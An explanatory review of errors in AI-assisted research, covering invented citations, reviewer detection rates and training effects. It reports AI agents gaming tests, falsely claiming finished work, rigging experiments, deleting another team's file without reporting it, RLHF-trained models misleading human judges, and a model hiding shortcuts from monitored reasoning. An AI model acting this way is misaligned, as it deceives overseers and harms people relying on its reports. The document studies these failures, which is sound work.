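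By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Both audits show a fast rise in invented references, but their estimates of the level differ widely. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet letter's figure for the open-access part of the same archive at the end of 2025 is 51.3 per 10,000 papers.

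Weaknesses in both methods could explain why Zhao's estimate is higher. Topaz's team started from identifiers, so it may have missed invented references that had none. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, quotes Topaz as calling the counts "conservative underestimates". Zhao's team counts any increase in failed searches as invention, so its estimate would be too high if authors began citing more web pages that the filters missed, or more papers too new for the databases. However, the excess is larger in papers whose abstracts look more AI-written, which supports the estimate. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, which differ by more than a factor of twenty.

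Conference proceedings show the same upward trend on a smaller scale. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found apparently invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 a year later. In that audit, software flagged 464 suspicious references across several venues, and people could confirm only 30 as invented.

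İlter's audit shows the risk of relying on software alone. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references in the 50 survey papers could not be found. Most of these failures were errors by the audit program, which had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made genuine identifiers look invented. İlter checked the flagged identifiers against the papers' source files, and none of those that could be matched to a reference turned out to be invented. The corrected rate is 0.14%.

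The first version of the audit had also missed invented references, because it extracted no references at all from three of the four papers that contained invented ones. Even in the improved audit, the automatic checks put only 5 of the 13 invented references in the categories meant for likely fabrications. Most of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm the reference.

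### Why a rising count need not mean worse models

Zhao and colleagues point out that invented references kept increasing while models gained better reasoning and the ability to search the web. This could happen even if newer models invent a smaller share of the references they supply, because the rate in the literature also depends on how many references come from models. If models supply 1% of all references and invent 40% of those, 0.4% of all references are invented. If a better model invents only 10%, but authors now get 10% of their references from it, the rate rises to 1%.

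The people who use the models may also have changed. Zhao's team found that authors who cited non-existent work had published far less than comparable authors before 2023, about 62% less on arXiv, but had largely caught up by 2025. This group now writes a larger share of papers, which raises the overall rate of invented references even if each author is as careful as before.

Audits that cover only accepted papers also understate how often references are invented in submitted manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in manuscripts they accepted.

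### Fixed tasks and harder ones

Errors on a benchmark, a fixed set of standard tasks for comparing models, usually become rarer as models improve. But the work people give models also changes. When a model becomes reliable at cleaning data, researchers may ask it to design the experiment as well.

A model that makes fewer errors on every kind of task can still have a higher overall error rate if researchers give it more hard tasks. Suppose an old model gets 10% of routine tasks and 60% of hard tasks wrong, and researchers give it 90 routine tasks and 10 hard ones. It makes 9 + 6 = 15 errors. A new model halves both rates, to 5% and 30%, but researchers now trust it with 40 routine tasks and 60 hard ones. It makes 2 + 18 = 20 errors, so the overall error rate rises from 15% to 20%.

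We don't know whether this is happening in research, because finding out would require a record of which tasks people hand over and how difficult those tasks are. There is better reason to think that difficulty affects how models fail. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists false proofs, exaggerated reports of unfinished work and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose. The paper argues that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, with impossible coding tasks as the extreme case.

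AI developers release safety reports called system cards with new models. In these reports, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely says it has completed the task.

The two percentages measure different behaviour, so they do not show that one model is more honest than the other. A model could rig a test and say so, which would count only towards the first figure, or leave the tests alone and lie about having finished, which would count only towards the second. Both figures come from impossible tasks, where the only honest outcome is to admit failure, so they measure what a model does when it cannot succeed, not how often it makes errors in ordinary work. To show that difficulty itself makes the behaviour more common, researchers would need to compare each model's rate with its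 own rate on easier tasks.

Many ideas do not work, so research agents will sometimes run experiments that fail. If an agent rigs an experiment so that it appears to succeed and then writes a paper about it, the main claim may be false even though the text reports the numbers accurately.

### Current cheating rates

A different test covers newer models and uses tasks that an agent can complete without cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

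Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times and counts instances of tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

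Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is an example of error frequency falling on a fixed set of tasks. Opus 5.5's 4.1% is not comparable with Opus 4.7's 45%, because only the 45% was measured on impossible tasks.

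Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Each of the 25 scenarios was run five times, so a rate of 0.8% is about one run in 125, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. But the scenarios are not research projects, so even the large differences do not show how many papers by each model would contain a serious error.

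### Errors that nobody could count

Estimates of cheating depend heavily on how people look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of agents on cybersecurity tasks. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the Cybench benchmark. The Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis gave 23 tasks to 22 models, audited every run individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the models had no special instructions.

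The figures use different denominators, which explains part of the difference. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts were successes that involved cheating, still about fifty times NIST's figure. The audits also covered different models. Instructions also affect the rate, and the strictest warning Kouremetis tried reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. NIST warns that its software may have missed some cases.

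*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by building known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can record each time an agent uses one. No person or other model has to judge whether the agent cheated. The count is reliable for those loopholes, but it may miss an agent that finds a different one.

Every measurement of errors in AI-written research includes only those that a person or program was able to find. Invented references dominate the figures partly because anyone can look up a title. Zhao and colleagues call them the most detectable form of the problem and say that a more common form is a real source cited for a claim it does not contain. Someone has to read the source to find that error, and an auditor may need the code and logs as well as the paper to find an experiment that an agent reported but never ran.

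## How many errors reviewers catch

The chance of catching an error depends on the error, who looks for it, how much time they have and what material they can see. A detectability figure, d, applies only to a particular combination of these. For example, a mistake that is obvious in a program's code can be invisible in the paper that describes the program's results.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave The AI Scientist v2 a classification task in which they had secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, the agent reported 100%. It got these scores without looking at the test answers, by running its experiments on part of the data or on data it made up. Its papers did not always mention this, so a reviewer might need the code to find out where the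 data came from.

### Reading the paper and reading the code

Luo and colleagues tested this agent and another, Agent Laboratory, for four ways in which automated research can go wrong:

- choosing easy benchmarks, so that a method looks better than it is
- data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training
- metric misuse, where the paper reports whichever measure of success looks best
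- post-hoc selection, where the agent tries many versions and reports the one with the best test score

The task was new, so no model could have met it in training. It involved sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

Neither agent leaked test data, and the team found no sign that either chose its metrics to make its results look better, although the choices were often arbitrary. But The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five levels when its instructions listed the best previous score on each benchmark, compared with 18.0% when they didn't.

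Both agents were prone to post-hoc selection. The researchers gave each agent's selection step five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. An agent that selects this way will tend to report scores that are partly due to luck, and readers can't detect this because the paper describes only the chosen experiment.

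The team then measured how much the extra material helps a reviewer. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the problem. Where the agents had not produced enough cases, the team planted the problem by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the problem.

| Material | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Correct judgements |
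|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Its catch rate was 47.0%, but it flagged sound projects almost as often. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where correct judgements rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the model could see in the code which data the training used.

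Even with everything available, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in five were flawed, about 60% of its flags would be false alarms. It was a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the logs, but it still could not find information that is missing from a paper.

Most tests give reviewers only the paper and use only errors that a reader could find there, so their catch rates don't apply to serious errors in general. If half of all serious errors leave a trace in the paper and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 40% of all serious errors.

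### Human reviewers

The best-known tests of human reviewers come from medical journals. In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise the results failed to support the conclusions.

In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and collected reports from 221 reviewers. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight, and *The Peer Review Process* notes that nobody found more than five. The experiment also varied whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether they had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in a study. None of these conditions made a significant difference to the number of errors found.

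The largest test, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. All the reviewers were sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Training had little effect, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

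Reviewers caught some errors far more often than others. More than 60% noticed that the assignment of patients to treatments was biased. Since reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, the average catch rate for the other eight must have been below 25%.

Journals usually rely on more than one reviewer, which raises d for the journal as a whole. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 60% chance of spotting an error, at least one will spot it 84% of the time. If each has a 25% chance, the figure is 44%, so a journal with two BMJ-style reviewers would still miss more than half of the less obvious errors.

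These trials are 18 to 28 years old and used only papers written by people. The newer figure for humans, from *EduPanel*, concerns ratings of teaching videos. Most of the recent experiments with planted errors test AI reviewers rather than human ones. There is no good measurement of how many serious errors today's human reviewers catch in AI-written papers.

### Early tests of AI reviewers

AI reviewers missed most naturally occurring errors in a May 2025 test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. Each error had led to a correction or retraction, and the papers' own authors had admitted it. Ten models were asked to list every error in each paper. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and no other model found more than about 10%.

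How many errors a model caught, and which model caught more, depended heavily on the kind of error. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images and almost none of the faulty proofs.

Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported were on the list of known errors. The scoring counted every other report as a false alarm, although a paper with one admitted error may well contain others. Son and colleagues argue from case studies that genuine unlisted errors were very unlikely. But Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker found several real mistakes in the average machine-learning paper, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The checker used a stronger model and counted minor mistakes, so both results may be right, but 6.1% is best treated as a minimum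 for the share of o3's reports that were correct.

SPOT includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the ones that are hardest to notice. It also leaves out most of the easy ones, because many of its errors had already got past the authors and peer reviewers. These omissions bias the difficulty of the sample in opposite directions.

*FLAWS*, published in November 2025, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into the main claims of 623 papers accepted at a large machine-learning conference. It then removed errors that were too easy to find, including any found by a fresh copy of the model that had written them. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained.

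Some papers failed to compile, which left 713, each with one planted error. Five models could each list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but its top-ranked passage was the error in only 9.0%. An editor who checked every passage it listed, up to ten per paper, would still miss most of the errors.

These rates would have been higher without the filter, which also complicates comparing the two models that wrote the errors. All five reviewers caught a smaller share of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's (28.3% and 39.3%, respectively, for DeepSeek's model). This may mean that stronger models make less visible mistakes, or just that GPT-5 was better at removing its own easy ones.

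### Twelve AI reviewers compared

The most detailed test so far is by Zubeldia and colleagues (November 2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were of four types: misreported sources, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as a method that contradicts the results. Each type had subtle, clear and blatant versions. One blatant error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract from 14 to 140.

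Reviewers saw three altered copies of each paper, each with one error of every type, and an unaltered copy to measure false alarms. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had identified the planted errors.

Eight of the twelve reviewers came from running four systems with two prompts each, a one-sentence request for a referee report and almost 6,000 words of instructions. The systems were three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. The other four reviewers were three publicly available review tools and the team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, which reads cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers.

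SKEPTHICAL had the highest total in astrophysics, at 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with the long instructions had the highest in machine learning, at 81.1%.

| Error type | SKEPTHICAL, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
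| General | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

At the other extreme, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. A model can evidently learn to write text that resembles a review without learning to find errors.

**Misreported sources** were the hardest type in both fields. For example, one altered paper cited a result about dark-matter annihilation but omitted the condition that it applied only to some of the ways the particles can annihilate. A reviewer has to open the cited paper to see the problem. SKEPTHICAL always tries to do this for the claims it selects. Claude Code could have done so too, but the records of its astrophysics runs show that it never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught at most 26.7% of these errors there. Likewise, requiring code and logs would help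 a journal's reviewers only if they read them.

Without looking anything up, the general models did much better on sources in machine learning. This was partly because anyone familiar with the field could reject more of the planted errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. But the models also caught more of the errors that should have required checking the source, presumably because their training covered the machine-learning literature better. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in fields that their training covered thinly.

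### Subtle errors and serious errors

Blatant errors were usually easier to catch than subtle ones. Across the capable systems, the catch rate for misreported sources in astrophysics rose from 8.7% for subtle errors to 13.1% for clear ones and 24.3% for blatant ones. For inconsistent numbers, it rose from 53.6% to 72.0%. The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of all subtle errors.

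However, reviewers sometimes caught clear errors less often than subtle ones. In astrophysics, they caught 47.3% of subtle errors in mathematics but 40.4% of clear ones. For general problems, the catch rate was 53.5% for subtle errors and 41.0% for clear ones in astrophysics, and 71.1% and 45.2% in machine learning. The subtle general problems were things like typos ("affect" for "effect"), while the clear ones included references to nonexistent evidence and methods that contradicted the results. For example, one altered paper justified a choice of data by mentioning "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper.

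So the grades measure how large or conspicuous a change is within its type, not how much it damages a paper's claims. A typo counts as much towards the 81.1% total as an invented check does. Because the totals are catch rates for serious and trivial errors combined, d for serious errors alone could be higher or lower. The results for general problems suggest that it may be lower, at least for errors that require a reader to compare distant parts of a paper.

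### Time and instructions

How many errors a model catches depends on its instructions. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code took about 1.4 minutes per astrophysics paper and caught 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, it took 8.7 minutes, wrote and ran programs to check the numbers, and caught 61.0%. The extra time explains only part of the improvement, because the long instructions also described what to look for. A shorter, 471-word prompt that did little more than name the four kinds of error produced most of the improvement.

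*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found a similar effect with two older models that anyone can download. The models reviewed conference papers containing 145 planted contradictions and caught 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Giving the models the figures as well as the text made them catch fewer errors and award higher scores.

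A prompt that catches more errors can also produce more false alarms. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of errors with the 471-word prompt and 61.3% with the longer one. But judges rejected 17.1% of its objections to the unaltered papers with the shorter prompt, compared with 3.4% with the longer one. Most of the additional false alarms concerned mathematics. Across the leading systems, judges rejected 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of general ones. An author therefore has good reason to doubt an AI reviewer's claim of a mistake in an equation more than its claim of a contradiction in the text.

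These rates are shares of objections, but the totals for SKEPTHICAL give a rough upper limit on the share of papers affected. It raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and judges found about three of those objections clearly false, so at most about three papers, or 20%, received a clear false alarm. In machine learning, the limit is four papers out of 15.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, such a system is hard to use for deciding which papers to accept. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven objections per unaltered paper. If an editor rejected every paper with a valid objection, hardly anything would be published. Somebody still has to decide which objections undermine a main claim, and neither the catch rates nor the false-alarm rates measure how well an AI reviewer does that.

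One of the researchers repeated the panel's judging for one astrophysics paper without seeing its decisions, and agreed with 127 of the 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with a catch that the researcher rejected, so the published catch rates may be slightly too high. The judges of false alarms agreed with each other much less often, and no person checked their verdicts.

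### Why the results are not a trend

The best scores in these tests are 21.1% in May 2025, 39.1% in November 2025 and 81.1% in November 2026. AI reviewers have very probably improved, but the scores can't be read as a steady improvement because the tests differ in almost every respect. SPOT contains natural errors, many of them in images. FLAWS contains errors that had survived an attempt to find them. Zubeldia and colleagues used no such filter and included typos.

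Measuring a trend in catch rates would require giving old and new models the same test. Litvak tested a few successive versions on one set of errors in 2026, with mixed results. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 56 of 100 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 71. But Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and the later Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. All these models now have successors, so the best current catch rates may be higher than any published.

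The figures also don't show whether AI reviewers are better than human ones. The BMJ reviewers found about 30% of major errors and the best AI systems found 70% to 80%, but no experiment described here tested both on the same papers.

### Information that is missing

Litvak's test shows how much a catch rate depends on which errors are planted. The first set of errors was so easy that the models found almost all of them. Litvak made the next versions harder, mainly by deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

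The eleven systems in the final comparison each caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which planted errors in papers from eight fields, also had a best result of about 71%. The similar top results give some support to the method, but may be partly a coincidence, since the designers chose how difficult to make the errors.

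The gain from 71 to 93 shows that different systems catch different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found the same in astrophysics, where the source and number errors caught by SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code, both strong reviewers, overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Rerunning the same model helped much less. Litvak reran the general models three times and found no additional errors.

Pooling the reviews catches more errors but gives an editor many more comments to read. The eleven systems together caught 93 errors and made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. GPT-5.5 alone caught 71 errors with 51 comments per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were correct, so it is unclear how much work an editor would need to do to find the 93 catches.

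Even with their findings pooled, the eleven systems missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. If all the errors had been equally hard to catch and the systems' misses unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

One of them was in a paper that had originally stated whether the study was preregistered (whether the researchers had published their plan in advance) and that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Those statements had been removed, so readers could no longer rule out that the researchers had tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. No system flagged the omission. A missing statement is harder to notice than a wrong number, which can be compared with another number, because the reviewer has to know that the statement ought to be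 there.

People also have trouble spotting omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A checklist can help with standard items. For example, a journal can require every paper to state whether the study was preregistered, and an editor or a simple program can look for the statement.

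A checklist is less useful when an author's required statement is false. The post-hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found is also an omission, because the paper leaves out the failed attempts. An agent that ran 50 experiments and wrote up one could still claim in the paper that it reported everything, and only a record of all 50 would reveal the omission.

Seven omissions are too few to give a reliable rate, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand. It is also unknown how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, so planted errors are of limited use for estimating how many natural errors remain.

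### Proofs that a computer can check

Error detection comes closest to 100% in mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, it rejects any invalid proof, including one with a gap that a tired referee might overlook.

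This certainty covers only the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the claim the paper makes in ordinary language. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. An author who forgets this can prove a correct theorem about the wrong quantity. The definitions may also contain conditions that no object satisfies, in which case Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such objects, because no counterexample exists.

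A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the paper. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but the person is as likely to miss something as in ordinary review.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. About 42% of the results came with Lean proofs, and readers had to rely on people or AI reviewers to find mistakes in the other 58%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, about 0.4%, within a day. That figure reflects only what somebody noticed in that time, so it is a poor estimate of how many of the manuscripts contain a serious error.

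Most research can't be checked in this way. A formal proof can establish that a statistical method has a certain property, but not that an agent ran the experiment or that its data are real. Even the mathematics in an ordinary paper is hard to check with software, because it first has to be translated into code. SKEPTHICAL uses one language model to translate the equations and another to check the translation before the algebra software runs. In astrophysics, this process identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that SKEPTHICAL caught. Language models that read the paper found most of the others.

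## Why better models can make errors harder to catch

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on which errors are present, so it can fall when the author improves, even if the reviewers stay the same. It can also fall because training has made a model better at pleasing reviewers, because familiar warning signs disappear, because the errors are unfamiliar, or because reviewers pay less attention. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and some of them would not increase the number of errors that reach readers.

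### Easy errors disappear first

Suppose a model writes 100 papers containing 30 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A better model makes only 5 obvious errors in the same number of papers. The table shows what happens if it makes as many subtle errors as the first model, and if it makes a few more.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Average detectability |
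|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 10 | 29 | 11 | 72.5% |
| Better model, same number of subtle errors | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 43% |
| Better model, more subtle errors | 5 | 14 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 38% |

In the middle row, average detectability has dropped by almost 30 points, yet fewer errors go undetected. Reviewers are as good as before at finding each kind of error, and they catch a smaller share overall only because most of the easy errors are gone. A lower average therefore doesn't by itself mean that more errors go undetected. That happens only if the number of subtle errors grows, in this example to more than 13.

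The number of undetected errors can grow when a better model replaces some obvious errors with subtle ones. A model that used to cite a paper that doesn't exist may now cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Removing an obvious error reduces undetected errors by only 0.1 on average, because reviewers would have caught it 90% of the time. Replacing it with a subtle error adds 0.7, because the chance of missing the error rises from 10% to 80%. One replacement cancels out seven removals, so undetected errors increase if subtle errors have replaced more than one in eight of the 25 obvious errors the model no longer makes. Giving the model harder tasks can have the same effect.

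Obvious errors should disappear first because developers and authors can only fix what they notice. In the extreme case, authors check their drafts with the same AI tool that the journal uses. Suppose the tool catches 28 of 40 errors and the authors correct those 28 before submitting. The journal's run will then find almost none of the remaining 12 because, as Litvak found, rerunning a model tends to turn up little new. The journal's catch rate falls from 70% to nearly zero, but it publishes the same 12 errors as it would have without the authors' check.

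Evidence is mixed on whether obvious errors disappear first. Moe-Pryce saw blatant hallucinations vanish from one journal's submissions, but the audits of biomedical papers found that invented references, which anyone can catch by looking them up, were still increasing in early 2026. Many authors evidently skip even easy checks. None of these sources tracked subtle errors separately, so it is unknown whether their number has grown.

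### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of error, this training doesn't discourage it, and may even reward answers that make errors easier to overlook.

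Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models, now long out of date. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For each task, the team picked 250 questions and had people judge the model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The 35 judges for the reading task had three minutes per answer. The 10 judges for the programming task, all students with experience in the language, had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own test cases.

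For the reading task, the team used rewards from two models. One was a general preference model trained on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. The other was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

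| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their answers more often. The percentages in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the miss rate is unlikely to have risen because easy errors disappeared. It grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 in all three cases, so the models would have had to make about 33% to 38% fewer errors to keep the number of undetected errors level.

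The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, a judge cited its made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree.

After RLHF, the programming model began to write convoluted, hard-to-read programs, so the judges relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find. The later version also made fewer of the common errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. It was wrong about as often as before, but in places where people were less likely to look.

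The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not simply stopped trying.

### A flaw in the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems in this work's code when they tried to build on it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During RLHF for the reading task, the software cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The reading model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could mainly improve how persuasively the reading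 model wrote. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers would have been. If people had approved wrong answers at the original rates of 46.7% before training and 70.2% after it, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from roughly 24% (51% × 46.7%) to roughly 20% (28% × 70.2%). So even if the repaired training had made errors as much harder to spot as the original training did, the gain in accuracy would have meant that people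 approved fewer wrong answers overall.

The programming result has held up better. The software also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on that task.

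That version also includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting off long texts is common outside the richest laboratories and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit, because reviewers often judge a paper without reading its sources. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these conditions. Its results are good evidence that training can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor the rater can tell what is true, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when the right answer can be found. In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

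The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say products trained on user feedback have already misled people. Later studies support this general concern but don't measure how often people miss errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of how people's preferences can distort the reward and make a model more likely to agree with its users.

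### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

In a more recent case, a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run at Google accidentally also covered the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, October 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

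If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone searching the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that tying the penalty to the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

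This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google gives it as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. The run concerns a model's working notes rather than finished papers, but a careful reviewer of AI-written research would want to read those notes too. Logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer recognise flawed projects, and logs will help less if training has taught the agent to leave out the parts that would reveal the flaws.

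### Polish no longer separates good work from bad

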